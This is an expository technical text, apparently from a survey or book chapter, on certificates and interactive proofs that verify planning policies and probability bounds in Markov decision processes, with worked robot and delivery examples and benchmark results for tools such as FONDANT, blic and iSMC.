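A certificate can also represent the invariant and the ranks as binary decision diagrams, which test the variables one at a time in a fixed order and merge identical parts. Critics of universal planning, which seeks an action for every possible state, had objected that such plans could grow exponentially with the number of variables. Jensen and Veloso, who report this objection, think decision diagrams often avoid such growth in models with a regular structure, but not in the worst case. The order of the variables can greatly affect a diagram's size.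 For the formula "(x1 and y1) or (x2 and y2) or (x3 and y3)", extended to more pairs, the diagram grows linearly if each x is next to its y, but exponentially under a bad order.

Combining two diagrams with "and" or "or" takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes. If all the diagrams stay small, the verifier can build the diagram of counterexamples and check whether it is the constant "false" without further help from the prover. But the diagrams' sizes can multiply with each operation until the result no longer fits in memory.

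### Policies without a small certificate

Short certificates cannot exist for every strong cyclic policy unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Suppose every such policy had circuits I, r and c of polynomial size. A policy would then be strong cyclic if and only if

there is a small certificate such that, for all s and o, (s, o) is not a counterexample.

Questions of this form, with one "there is" followed by one "for all" and a quick test, belong to the second level of the hierarchy. But Goldsmith and colleagues' construction shows that checking strong cyclic policies in succinct models is PSPACE-hard. All of PSPACE would therefore lie in the second level, including every higher level of the hierarchy. This argument doesn't use the circuit c, because each action in the construction has only one outcome.

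In *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, Bäckström and Jonsson (2014) prove a similar theorem about the plans themselves. They study planning without random outcomes, where a plan may still need exponentially many steps, and ask whether a short program could produce the plan one action at a time, taking only polynomial time between actions. If every solvable problem had a plan with such a program, and the programs could be verified within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, then PSPACE would again lie in the second level. As with the certificates above, one could decide whether a problem is solvable by guessing a program and verifying it.

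They give an example that shows why their theorem depends on how hard verification is. In one PSPACE-complete family of planning problems, at most one action is possible in every state that can occur. Each solvable problem can therefore be solved by a very short program that looks at the current state and takes the only possible action. By the argument above, these problems don't have short certificates in general. So a policy can be easy to write down and follow even when no small invariant and ranking function prove that it works.

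A program that could directly return any action in the plan, such as the billionth, would be even more useful. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that if every solvable problem had a plan with a short program of this kind, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, even if the programs could not be verified. For each n, they construct a planning problem whose only plan processes every logical formula of a standard form with n variables. The action at a known position for each formula depends on whether that formula is satisfiable. The short program would therefore encode the answers to exponentially many instances of an NP-complete problem.

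These are worst-case results, and the counter and the car with spare tyres show that particular policies can have tiny certificates. Shamir's protocol still applies when no small certificate exists or no one can find one.

### How planners produce certificates

Many planners normally compute an invariant and ranks as they work. Classical replanners, for example, first find an ordinary plan by assuming that the planner can choose the outcome of every action. Whenever an outcome could lead to a state without a plan, the replanner computes one from that state. It stops when every state that can occur has a stored plan. The conditions that Geffner and Geffner list for this method amount to a certificate, in which the states with stored plans form the invariant and the length of each state's plan is its rank. For the robot, the plan stored for A is "grip the box, then arrive", so A has rank 2,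 and the plan for B is "arrive", so B has rank 1.

Geffner and Geffner's planner encodes the search for a policy as a logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver, which looks for an assignment that satisfies the formula. The policy is a controller with k nodes, each with one action and a list of facts that must be true whenever the policy is at that node. The formula has variables for each node's action and facts, and for two other properties.

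- ReachI(n) is true if the policy can get from the first node to node n. It must be true for the first node, and if it is true for a node, it must be true for all the node's successors.
- ReachG(n, j) is true if the goal node is at most j steps from node n. For j + 1 steps, at least one successor must be within j steps.

If ReachI is true of a node n, ReachG(n, k) must also be true. The nodes where ReachI is true therefore form the invariant, and the rank of n is the smallest j for which ReachG(n, j) is true. To search for strong policies, the planner changes "at least one successor" to "all successors". It starts with k = 2 nodes and adds one whenever the solver finds no solution. The robot needs three nodes, one each for picking, carrying and the goal.

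Because the invariant has a simple form, a verifier can check a solution of this formula in polynomial time, which is easier than the coNP check for general circuits. Each fact on a node's list must either be on the previous node's list or be an effect of the action between them, and that action must not make the fact false. Some policies need a larger certificate in this form. Unless NP equals PSPACE, some solvable problems need more than polynomially many nodes.

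In Geffner and Geffner's experiments, which allowed an hour per problem, their planner had difficulty once a policy needed more than about 30 nodes. It solved none of 20 large problems with cars and spare tyres, while the replanner PRP solved all of them. Their planner did better on problems with many plans that look promising but succeed only with luck. In one such set, where an agent has to dig up items and the nearest sites are unsafe, it solved all 30 of the smaller problems, and PRP solved 26 per cent.

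*FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) presents a planner for strong policies that writes the ranks into the policy. Each instruction ⟨x, a, r⟩ means that action a is suitable, with rank r, in every state where the facts in x are true. If several instructions apply, the policy follows one with the lowest rank. In the car example, the instruction for the last stretch needs to list only the car's position and an intact tyre, so it covers every combination of spares left behind.

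The planner works backwards from the goal in rounds. An instruction's rank is the number of the round in which the planner found it, so it may be much higher than the number of steps the policy takes. The planner adds an instruction only if, after every outcome of its action, an instruction with a lower rank applies, and it records which one. A verifier can use these records to check the instructions one at a time. The states in which some instruction applies form the invariant. In the modelling language, actions and goals can require facts to be true but not to be false. The method relies on this convention because it ensures that additional true facts cannot make an instruction fail.

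Aminof and colleagues tested their planner on 213 problems that have strong policies, with a limit of 30 minutes each. It solved all of them, taking at most 12.2 seconds on any one. PR2, a successor of PRP, solved 204, and Geffner and Geffner's planner solved 162. PR2 was faster on many of the easier problems. The tests measured the time needed to find policies but not the time a separate program would need to check them.

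Aminof and colleagues had to change two of the models to obtain these problems. In a set of 15 air-travel problems, actions could have no effect, which rules out a strong policy, so they removed that outcome. In a set of tyre problems, they removed the outcome in which changing a tyre fails. A strong cyclic policy can handle such failures by retrying the action, and PRP had found strong cyclic policies for all 15 travel problems in the earlier experiments.

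The planner can also show that no strong policy exists. If it runs out of instructions to add and none of those it has added applies in the initial state, an opponent can always choose outcomes that keep the policy from reaching the goal. Nine further test problems had no strong policy, and the planner showed this in under 4 seconds for each. Geffner and Geffner's planner reached the time limit on all nine. Checking a negative result takes more work, because the planner saves time by ignoring combinations of facts it has found to be impossible, and a verifier would have to confirm that they are.

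### Models with infinitely many states

The proof that a certificate guarantees success with probability 1 assumes a finite model. In an infinite model, the guarantee can fail. For example, suppose a policy's state is a whole number and its goal is 0. Each step raises the number by 1 with probability 2/3 and lowers it by 1 with probability 1/3. If the invariant contains all whole numbers from 0 upwards and each number is its own rank, all three conditions hold. But a policy that starts at 1 reaches 0 with probability only 1/2, because the number tends to rise. The proof doesn't apply because there is no highest rank R, and so no minimum chance of success that holds for every block of steps.

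When every outcome must lower the rank, the certificate remains sound in infinite models, but some winning policies have no certificate. In *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games*, Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2026) study games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. Their certificate is a single real-valued function f. The states where f is at least 0 form the invariant, which must include the initial state. From each state in the invariant outside the target, f must fall by at least 1 without becoming negative, after some move if it is the first player's turn and after every move if it is the opponent's. The minimum drop is necessary because f could otherwise fall forever while staying nonnegative, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

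In one of their examples, the opponent first chooses any real number x. The first player then subtracts 1 on each turn and wins when the result is negative. The first player always wins, but no certificate exists. If the opponent chooses a whole number n, f must afterwards be at least n + 1, because the first player needs n + 1 turns to get below zero. The initial value of f would therefore have to be higher than every whole number. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if the opponent has only finitely many choices at each step, a certificate exists whenever the first player can win. Using ordinals as ranks also covers the unlimited case, since some ordinals are larger than every whole number.

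Only the opponent's choices have to be finite. The Cinderella–Stepmother game starts with five empty buckets in a circle. On each turn the stepmother distributes one litre of water among them as she likes, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring buckets. The stepmother, who wins if a bucket overflows, has infinitely many possible moves, but her opponent Cinderella has only five.

Suppose each bucket holds 1.8 litres. The stepmother picks two buckets that are not neighbours, so Cinderella can empty only one of them each turn. In each of the first three rounds, the stepmother fills both to the same level. The level in the bucket Cinderella leaves is 0.5 litres after the first round, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. On her fourth turn the stepmother adds a whole litre to that bucket, which brings it to 1.875 litres and makes it overflow. The number of moves left is a valid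 rank, starting at 7 for the stepmother's four turns and Cinderella's three.

The same strategy works for any capacity below 2 litres, but it takes more turns as the capacity approaches 2. Earlier automated methods could solve the game only for particular capacities. Chatterjee and colleagues' tool found a strategy and a certificate for all capacities below 2 at once, in 0.9 seconds. It searches only for strategies and ranking functions made of polynomials, so it can fail to find a certificate even when one exists.

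## Certificates that bound a success probability

An invariant and a ranking function prove that a policy reaches its goal with probability 1. If the policy can fail permanently, no such certificate exists, and the prover has to certify a bound on the probability of success instead. In the fixed-point certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues, the prover gives every state s a value x(s) between 0 and 1 that bounds the probability of success from s. The verifier compares each value with the average value one step later, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, without calculating any success probability itself.

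For a fixed policy, goal states have the value 1, and the other states must meet the following conditions.

- For an upper bound, x(s) is at least the average of x over the next states.
- For a lower bound, x(s) is at most this average, and s has a finite rank if x(s) is above 0. As before, a non-goal state with a finite rank must have an outcome with a lower rank.

### A robot that can break down

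Suppose the robot that fetches a box from a shelf can now damage itself beyond repair. In state A, it grips the box with probability 0.6 and moves to B, misses with probability 0.3 and stays in A, and breaks with probability 0.1. In B, it delivers the box with probability 0.8 and drops it with probability 0.2, which returns it to A. A broken robot stays in the broken state.

The prover claims that the robot succeeds from A with a probability between 0.82 and 0.83.

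| State | Lower bound | Average one step later | Upper bound | Average one step later | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.6 · 0.96 + 0.3 · 0.82 = 0.822 | 0.83 | 0.6 · 0.967 + 0.3 · 0.83 = 0.8292 | 2 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.82 = 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.83 = 0.966 | 1 |
| broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

Each lower value is at most its average, and each upper value is at least its average, so the verifier accepts both bounds. The exact success probability is 0.48/0.58, or about 0.8276, from A and about 0.9655 from B.

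To see why the upper bound is sound, let p_k(s) be the probability of success from state s within k steps. p_0 is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so it does not exceed x at any state. If the same is true of p_k, then p_(k+1)(s), which is the average of p_k over the next states, is at most the average of x over those states, which is at most x(s). The bound therefore holds for every k, so it also holds for the probability of ever succeeding.

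The same argument does not work for lower bounds. Without the rank condition, the prover could give every state the value 1, including the broken one, and claim certain success, because each value would equal the average of its successors' values. The rank condition prevents this. The broken state's only successor is itself, and it cannot have a lower rank than itself, so its rank must be infinite and its value 0. The average at A is then only 0.9, so A cannot have the value 1.

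With ranks, the lower bound is sound in every finite model. Suppose x exceeds the true probability p somewhere, and let m be the largest excess. In a state s with excess m, x(s) is at most the average of x over the next states, while p(s) equals the average of p over them. The excess at s is therefore at most their average excess. None of them has an excess above m, so they all have excess m. Since x(s) is positive, s has a finite rank, and one of these next states has a lower rank. Repeating the argument leads to a goal state with excess m, which is a contradiction because x and p are both 1 there.

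The certificate for strong cyclic policies is a special case where x is 1 on a set I and 0 outside it. In a state in I, the average reaches 1 only if every outcome stays in I, which makes I an invariant. The rank condition then requires every non-goal state in I to have an outcome that lowers the rank. Such a certificate remains valid if the probabilities change but stay positive, while a numerical bound may fail. For example, if the robot breaks with probability 0.12 and misses with probability 0.28, the average at A falls to about 0.806, and the lower bound of 0.82 fails.

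### Bounds for every policy

A client may also want to know whether another policy would do better. In an explicit MDP, a list of values is enough to settle this, but in a succinct model even an interactive proof may not be. The verifier checks the upper-bound condition for every available action. Suppose the robot can also grip faster, which succeeds with probability 0.7, misses with probability 0.1 and breaks the robot with probability 0.2. Using the upper values from the table, the average for this action is 0.7 · 0.967 + 0.1 · 0.83, or about 0.76. This is below 0.83, so no policy that chooses between the two grips succeeds from A with probability above 0.83.

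A lower bound for the best policy needs only one suitable action in each state, but the same action must satisfy both conditions. Consider a robot that can either wait, which changes nothing, or try once, which delivers the box or breaks the robot with probability 1/2 each. If the certificate gives its state the value 1, waiting satisfies the condition on averages and trying satisfies the condition on ranks, yet no policy succeeds with probability above 1/2. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore either have the prover name the policy or count a drop in rank only if it comes from an action whose average is at least x(s). Trying has an average of 1/2, so its drop in rank does not count.

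These certificates also work for expected totals, such as the number of steps. In the earlier version of the robot example, picking and carrying each succeed with probability 1/2 and nothing breaks. The values 6 for A and 4 for B certify the average number of steps, because 6 = 1 + (6 + 4)/2 and 4 = 1 + 6/2.

### Rounding errors

The values in a certificate must be consistent with each other, as well as being correct bounds on the exact probabilities. For the robot that can break, 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B are both below the exact probabilities. But the average at A is 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.78, which is less than the 0.8 given for A, so the lower-bound check fails.

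Small rounding errors can therefore invalidate a certificate. Most programs that analyse MDPs use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. One standard method, interval iteration, produces a rising sequence by starting with the value 0 for every non-goal state and repeatedly replacing each value with its average. Once the program has dealt with loops such as the broken state, it also produces a falling sequence that starts from 1. In exact arithmetic, every list of values in the rising sequence satisfies the lower-bound inequalities, and every list in the falling sequence satisfies the upper-bound ones. With rounding, these inequalities can fail by a tiny amount. The checker built by Chatterjee and colleagues uses exact fractions, so a rounding error may make it reject an honest prover's certificate but cannot make it accept a false bound.

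The simplest remedy is for the prover to use exact fractions too. For the robot, it would compute 24/29 for A and 28/29 for B, which certify both an upper and a lower bound. But in larger models, the numerators and denominators can become very long.

Safe rounding still uses floating-point numbers but rounds every result down in the rising sequence and up in the falling one. This can slow the method down or stop it from converging. It also does not guarantee a valid certificate in practice, because the program first has to convert the model's probabilities to floating-point numbers, and some, such as 0.6, have no exact binary form.

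Smoothing moves each value only part of the way towards its average. For a chosen γ between 0 and 1, the new value is

γ · (old value) + (1 − γ) · (average).

Smoothing leaves the solutions unchanged, and a list that satisfies the inequalities for the smoothed step also satisfies them for the original one. It also makes the sequences eventually rise or fall strictly at every step, which makes them less sensitive to rounding, though they converge more slowly. The prover can combine smoothing with safe rounding.

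A prover with accurate probabilities can also create a margin by lowering each value by ε · h(s), where h(s) is the average number of steps before a run from s either succeeds or fails for good. Every lower-bound inequality then holds with ε to spare. For the robot, h(A) is about 2.8, so a margin of one millionth lowers the bound at A by less than three millionths.

### Farkas certificates and witnessing subsystems

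Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, had already proposed certificates for MDPs in which every policy eventually reaches either the goal or a designated failure state. Under this assumption, no other state's value can be justified circularly, so a lower bound needs no ranks. If a policy can circulate among some states forever, a preprocessing step must first merge them. The verifier must then trust the merging or check it separately, which is unnecessary with the fixed-point certificates.

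Farkas' lemma states that whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, a second list of numbers can prove it. For some claims this second list has a simple meaning: it gives the average number of times that a policy takes each action. The robot could claim 1.72 visits to A and 1.03 to B. The verifier checks that no state has more visits than arrivals:

1.72 ≤ 1 + 0.3 · 1.72 + 0.2 · 1.03 = 1.722

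1.03 ≤ 0.6 · 1.72 = 1.032

The 1 in the first line represents the start of the run. Each visit to B leads to the goal with probability 0.8, so the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.8 · 1.03 = 0.824. If several actions are available, the counts also describe a policy that chooses each action in proportion to its count.

Such a certificate can also show which parts of a model matter. Suppose a workshop repairs half of the broken robots and sends them back to A. A client who needs a success probability of 0.8 can ignore the workshop, because the values 0.82 for A, 0.96 for B and 0 for the workshop still satisfy the lower-bound inequalities. States A and B form a witnessing subsystem. This is a smaller model in which every transition to a deleted state counts as a failure and the plan still meets its threshold. Funke and colleagues prove that the states with positive values in a Farkas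 certificate form a witnessing subsystem, and that every witnessing subsystem has a matching certificate.

The subsystem alone is a poor certificate, because the verifier would have to calculate its success probability from scratch. Finding the smallest subsystem is also NP-complete, even for Markov chains without loops, although a polynomial-time algorithm exists if the chain is a tree. For other models, Funke and colleagues use a heuristic that solves a series of linear programs that penalise small positive values so that more of them become 0.

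A client may have several requirements at once, such as a server that must answer every request with a probability above 0.9 and fail with a probability below 0.01. Separate certificates could each rely on a different policy, so the prover instead gives expected visit counts, which describe a single policy. Suppose a van carries one parcel, and two customers each want at least a 40 per cent chance of receiving it. Always choosing the same customer would fail the other, but a certificate with an expected visit count of 0.5 for each customer shows that one policy can satisfy both. If each wanted at least 60 per cent, the prover could show that this is impossible by giving each requirement a weight. With weights of 1, the required probabilities add up to 1.2, but the two probabilities can add up to at most 1 under any policy.

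Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, extend this approach to long-run requirements, such as returning to a charging station infinitely often. The prover must identify sets of states in which a policy can stay forever and move from any state to any other. For each set, it names a central state and gives every other state two numbers, one to show that a path leads to the centre and one to show that a path leads back.

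These certificates grow linearly with the size of the MDP but exponentially with the number of requirements. Much of the difficulty is proving that no set meets all the requirements together. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete, so there cannot always be a short proof that none exists unless NP equals coNP.

### Formulas for the values in succinct models

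For a succinct model, the prover has to write the values, like the invariant and the ranks, as a formula or circuit. A simple bound often has a short formula even if the exact probability does not. Take the car that drives along a road with a spare tyre at every location, and add a 1 per cent chance on each stretch that the engine fails for good. With k stretches left and a working engine, the prover can claim the value

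x = 1 − 0.01k

for every state in the earlier invariant, and 0 elsewhere. After one more stretch the average is 0.99 · (1 − 0.01(k − 1)), which is never below x. For 20 stretches, the formula proves a success probability of at least 0.80, and the exact value is 0.99^20, or about 0.818.

No such shortcut is known for plans whose success depends on an arbitrary formula. In the delivery with three coin flips, suppose the model reveals one flip at a time. The exact value is 5/8 at the start, 1 after x1 = 1 and 1/4 after x1 = 0. Each value is the slow protocol's count at that point divided by the number of remaining outcomes. With 100 flips, a circuit that computes the exact values would have to solve a counting problem for every possible sequence of revealed flips.

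Liberatore studied circuits that compute exact value functions for plans with a limited number of steps. Such a circuit takes a state and the number of steps left and returns the expected reward, which equals the success probability if success earns a single reward of 1. Liberatore proved that checking such a circuit is coNP-complete if the possible outcomes of each action can be listed quickly. This condition excludes an action that tosses 100 coins, which has 2^100 possible outcomes, too many for the verifier to average over directly. Checking can be hard even when the circuit always returns 0. In the hardness proof, a state earns a reward only if it satisfies a given formula, so 0 is correct only if the formula is unsatisfiable.

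A small circuit that computes the value of each state also yields a small policy, which picks in each state an action whose expected value matches the stated one. But a small policy probably doesn't always have a small value function. Liberatore proves that deciding whether a value function of limited size achieves a given reward is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The same question for policies is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that can be solved by guessing a short answer and checking it with a PP oracle. If every small policy had a small value function, the two questions would be equivalent and the two classes would be equal.

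The difficulty remains when certificates give bounds instead of exact values. Suppose every true threshold claim about a short loop-free plan had a small circuit that computes a lower bound. We could then decide such a claim by guessing the circuit and checking that no state violates the inequality. This would put the PP-complete threshold problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which would then collapse.

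### Infinite and continuous state spaces

The proof of the lower bound uses a state with the largest excess, which may not exist in an infinite model. The bound can then be false, as in the previous section's random walk, where a number rises by 1 with probability 2/3 and falls by 1 with probability 1/3, and the goal is 0. Assigning the value 1 to every number satisfies the inequalities, with each number as its own rank, but from 1 the walk reaches 0 with probability only 1/2.

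Certificates for such models use supermartingales, quantities whose expected next value never exceeds their current value, like a gambler's money in a game that does not favour the gambler. In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) combine two non-negative functions, V0 and V1, on a chosen region I. V0 must not rise on average inside I and must be at least 1 everywhere outside it. V1 must fall on average by at least some fixed ε in every non-goal state in I.

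V0 limits the chance of leaving the region. If the process leaves with probability q, the expected value of V0 at that moment is at least q but cannot exceed V0(s0), its value at the initial state s0, so q is at most V0(s0). V1 ensures that the process cannot stay in the region forever without reaching the goal, because V1 is non-negative and so cannot keep falling. The success probability is therefore at least 1 − V0(s0).

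For the random walk, the prover can take I to be the numbers from 0 to 9, with

V0(n) = (1 − 2^−n)/(1 − 2^−10) and V1(n) = 10 − n.

Inside the region, on average, V0 stays constant and V1 falls by 1/3 per step. For a walk starting at 1, the certificate proves a success probability of at least 0.4995. If the region ends below 20 instead of 10, the bound is within one millionth of 1/2. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy use a walk that rises with probability 0.51, for which the bound improves more slowly as the region grows. Starting from 10, this walk reaches 0 with probability about 0.67, but a certificate whose region ends below 50 proves only that the probability is at least 0.62.

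The paper shows that a suitable region always exists for any requirement that does not depend on how a run begins, such as visiting a set of states infinitely often. Reaching a goal also qualifies if the process stays there. The region's bound can be as close to the true probability as desired, and in finite models some region gives the exact probability. But these theorems do not provide a short formula for V0 or V1. The paper's algorithm searches only for polynomials of a chosen degree, so it may return a weaker bound or none.

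*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) also combines a safety function with a progress function for tasks that a system must perform repeatedly. The safety function bounds the probability of leaving a region, and the progress function shows that the system otherwise performs the task infinitely often with probability 1.

In control problems, where a state may consist of positions and speeds, researchers have replaced polynomials with neural networks. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses a single function V to show that a policy reaches a target before any unsafe state with probability at least ρ. V must be at most 1 in every initial state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state. Outside the target, wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ), it must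 fall on average by at least some ε > 0. For ρ = 0.99, a run could become unsafe only if V rose from at most 1 to at least 100, and a non-negative supermartingale does this with probability at most 1/100.

A training program proposes a network for V, and a separate verifier checks it. The verifier cannot test every state, so it tests a grid of points and uses a bound on how steeply the policy, the model and V can change between them. At each grid point, V must fall by enough to cover the worst possible change within the surrounding cell. If the check fails, the verifier refines the grid or returns the failing points for further training. The guarantee depends only on this check, so the training method does not have to be reliable.

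The check takes more computation when the success probability is high. For ρ = 0.999999, V must rise from 1 to a million between the initial and the unsafe states, and a function that steep needs a very fine grid. With d dimensions, halving the spacing multiplies the number of cells by 2^d. Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of V, which has to rise only from 0 to about 13.8. This makes the condition on the average stricter, because exponentials give more weight to large values, but in their experiments the change still helped overall. With this change and tighter bounds on the networks' steepness, they verified success probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent.

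*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies neural certificates to systems that change continuously in time under random noise. A valid certificate with parameter β proves that the probability of success is at least 1 − 1/β, which is 99.9 per cent when β = 1,000. The paper covers training a certificate for a given controller and training the two together.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, may already produce a function that can serve as a certificate. Many of its algorithms estimate a value function V, the expected sum of future rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t times as much for some γ below 1. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that with suitable rewards

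W = 1/(1 − γ) − V

is a supermartingale certificate for a policy that meets its requirement with probability 1. The theorem also covers infinite and continuous models, provided that the average time to reach a rewarded state has an upper bound where the certificate needs a fixed drop.

For the robot that cannot break and whose actions succeed with probability 1/2, let every step at the goal earn a reward of 1 and let γ = 0.9. W is then about 4.17 in A, 2.88 in B and 0 at the goal. In one step, W falls on average by about 0.65 from A and 0.79 from B, so the check succeeds. If the robot can break, W is 10 in the broken state and never falls, so the check correctly fails.

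Abate, Contro and colleagues ran their experiments on a small grid world with finitely many states. They computed V by solving its equations instead of learning it, and the resulting certificates passed the check. A learned value function would be only approximate, so it could fail the inequalities even for a good policy, just as rounded probabilities can.

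## How interactive and certificate-based checkers perform on benchmarks

The theorems so far bound the chance of accepting a false claim, but they don't show how long an honest prover and a verifier take on realistic models. The main obstacle for interactive proofs was the honest prover, which goes through all possibilities one by one in the classical protocols. Practical solvers use data structures that avoid this enumeration, and in 2023 Couillard and colleagues presented a protocol whose messages such a solver can produce with little extra work.

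### Polynomials inside a decision diagram

They found that a solver that uses binary decision diagrams has already computed the polynomials the prover needs. The diagram for the delivery tests x1 first. If x1 = 1, the van arrives. If x1 = 0, the diagram tests x2 and then x3, and the van arrives only if both are 1. The same diagram also defines a polynomial. If a node tests x and its two branches have the values a (for x = 0) and b (for x = 1), the node has the value

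x · b + (1 − x) · a.

At the point (10, 5, 7) from the sum-check example, the node for x3 has the value 7, the node for x2 has the value 5 · 7 = 35, and the node for x1 has the value 10 · 1 + (1 − 10) · 35 = −305. The prover thus finds g(10, 5, 7) by visiting three nodes. At (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), the nodes have the values 1/2, 1/4 and 5/8, and 5/8 is the success probability. A diagram always gives the multilinear polynomial, even if variables repeat in the original formula.

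The protocol also needs polynomials of degree 2, which arise when a gate multiplies two multilinear polynomials. The solver produces these on the way to its answer. To combine two diagrams f and g with "and", it splits both at their top variable x and then combines the parts for x = 1 (f1 and g1) and the parts for x = 0 (f0 and g0). Between these two steps it holds

x · f1 · g1 + (1 − x) · f0 · g0,

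which is the product fg after degree reduction in x. For example, if f is x1 and g is x1x2, the product is x1²x2. Splitting at x1 leaves x2 on one side and 0 on the other, which gives x1x2. Each half-finished diagram therefore represents one stage of the degree reduction. Couillard and colleagues add bookkeeping nodes that preserve these stages, so the prover only has to evaluate them at the points the verifier picks. This takes time proportional to the total size of the diagrams.

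The tool blic counts the satisfying assignments of formulas that may contain quantifiers. On standard benchmarks of quantified formulas, it was competitive with leading solvers that produce no proof, and it could outperform proof-producing solvers that use decision diagrams. The prover and verifier exchanged about a tenth of the data that existing proof formats require, and the verifier ran several orders of magnitude faster than a checker for those formats. The soundness error was at most 10^−10.

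Because blic counts assignments, a supplier could also use it to prove the success probability of a loop-free plan such as the delivery plan. The method works only if the diagrams fit into memory.

### Checking the trace of a model checker

For policies with loops, a client needs a model checker, a program that determines whether a system has a given property. Czerner and colleagues extended the method to model checking in iSMC. Its solver and prover run on the same powerful machine, where the solver finds the answer and the prover reuses the solver's diagrams. Its verifier can run on the client's computer. iSMC accepts any property in computation tree logic, including AG EF goal, which defines a strong cyclic policy.

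The iSMC experiments used hardware designs, so its use for policies is an inference from the properties it accepts. The client would describe the model and the policy together as one transition relation, with a transition from each state to every outcome of the policy's action. Goal states and dead ends would get a transition back to themselves, because the logic assumes that every run continues forever. The solver would then work backwards from the goal. For the robot that fetches a box from a shelf, with and without a state C for a broken box, the computation would look like this:

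| Solver's step | Box cannot break | Box can break |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the goal | goal | goal |
| Add states with a transition into the set | B, goal | B, goal |
| Add again | A, B, goal | A, B, goal |
| Add again | no change | no change |
| Take all other states | none | C |
| Add states with a transition into the set | no change | B, C |
| Add again | – | A, B, C |
| Add again | – | no change |
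| Is the start state A outside the set? | yes, so the property holds | no, so the property fails |

The search works backward from the goal and finds every state that can reach it. A state found in round n is at distance n from the goal, so the round numbers match the values of the ranking function in a certificate. The remaining steps find every state from which the policy could lead to a state with no path to the goal.

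The prover sends the verifier a trace of this computation. It lists the operations on diagrams and includes an assertion for each decision the program made, such as "this round changed nothing". The verifier treats the list as a circuit with one gate per operation. For example, a state has a transition into a set if the policy can lead from it to some next state in the set. The circuit expresses "some next state" as an "or" of the cases 0 and 1 for each variable. The verifier can then check the assertions without building any diagrams.

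1. If an assertion states that two gates compute the same set, the verifier picks a random field element for every variable and asks for the values of both polynomials there. It rejects if the values differ. If an assertion states that two sets differ, the prover names a point where their polynomials have different values.
2. The verifier then goes through the circuit from the last gate to the first. If it holds several claims about one gate, it first merges them into a single claim about a random point.
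3. It asks for the values of the gate's inputs at that point, checks that they combine to the claimed value, and continues with claims about the inputs. Degree reduction works as in Shamir's protocol.
4. At the end, all the claims concern single variables or constants, and the verifier checks them itself.

The random test for equal sets works because two different multilinear polynomials in n variables agree on at most a fraction n/|F| of all points. For a trace with N operations, the soundness error of the whole protocol is at most (4nN + n)/|F|. With 200 variables, a million operations and the prime used in the experiments, |F| = 2^61 − 1, this bound is about 3.5 × 10^−10.

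Czerner and colleagues took their benchmarks from a 2025 competition for hardware model checkers and kept the 53 that iSMC could handle within 15 minutes. The verifier took at most 3.6 seconds and was on average 33.4 times faster than the prover. Solving an instance and proving the answer took on average twice as long as only solving it. The soundness error never exceeded 2.54 × 10^−7.

The iSMC solver itself was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that provides no proofs. Czerner and colleagues say this is mainly because iSMC does not yet support finding all predecessors of a set in one combined step, since certifying that operation directly is an open problem. Multiplying the two averages suggests that the server takes roughly twelve times as long to produce a proved answer as NuSMV takes to produce an unproved one. Some researchers have instead proved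 the code of a model checker correct, which makes certificates unnecessary, but the developers must then update the proof whenever they change the program.

The verifier's time is proportional to the length of the trace, which can be exponentially long. For the 100-bit counter, the trace would contain about 2^100 rounds, because each state has only one predecessor and so each round of the backward search adds only one state. Yet the counter has a tiny certificate. By contrast, the policy that waits for 100 heads in a row needs an enormous number of flips on average, but the backward search ends after about 100 rounds.

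In the experiments, traces were usually much shorter than the computations they described, but on a few benchmarks with long traces and small diagrams, the verifier took almost as long as the prover. Czerner and colleagues mention that the solver could keep every trace polynomial by doubling the length of the paths it considers in each round, which reverses the repeated halving in Shamir's protocol. The verifier would then always run in polynomial time, but the solver would be much slower.

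### A prover that forgets earlier questions

The solver builds its circuit from the inputs to the final result, but the verifier starts its queries at the final result. The prover therefore has to keep every diagram until the solver has finished, even those the solver no longer needs. To save memory, Czerner and colleagues also provide a version in which the verifier makes its queries in the solver's order, so the program can discard a diagram soon after using it.

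This version is sound only if the prover forgets earlier questions. Consider the formula "x and x", which is true for one of the two values of x. A prover who claims that it is true for both must send a polynomial p for the formula before degree reduction, with p(0) + p(1) = 2. The true polynomial, x², fails this check because its values add up to 1. In the original order, the verifier then picks a random r and tests whether p(r) = r², and a false polynomial of degree 2 passes for at most two values of r. In the reversed order, the prover has already seen r. If r = 10 and the parties calculate modulo 97, it can send

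p(x) = x² + 51x + 72.

Modulo 97, its values at 0 and 1 are 72 and 27, which add up to 2, and its value at 10 is 3, the same as 10², so the false claim passes both checks.

If no answer depends on earlier questions, the reversed order has the same soundness bound as the original. Czerner and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a prover that may contain bugs but is not malicious, for example if the verifier can inspect its code and confirm that it stores nothing between questions. A client who cannot see the code on the supplier's server has no way to enforce the assumption.

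The reversed order and a better diagram library together cut memory use by a factor of about 16 on average, compared with the 2023 system on the same benchmarks. With both changes, the system also ran 2.26 times faster on average and 73 times faster in the best case, and it solved four more instances. A client who suspects the supplier of cheating needs the original order, so they cannot count on the full memory saving.

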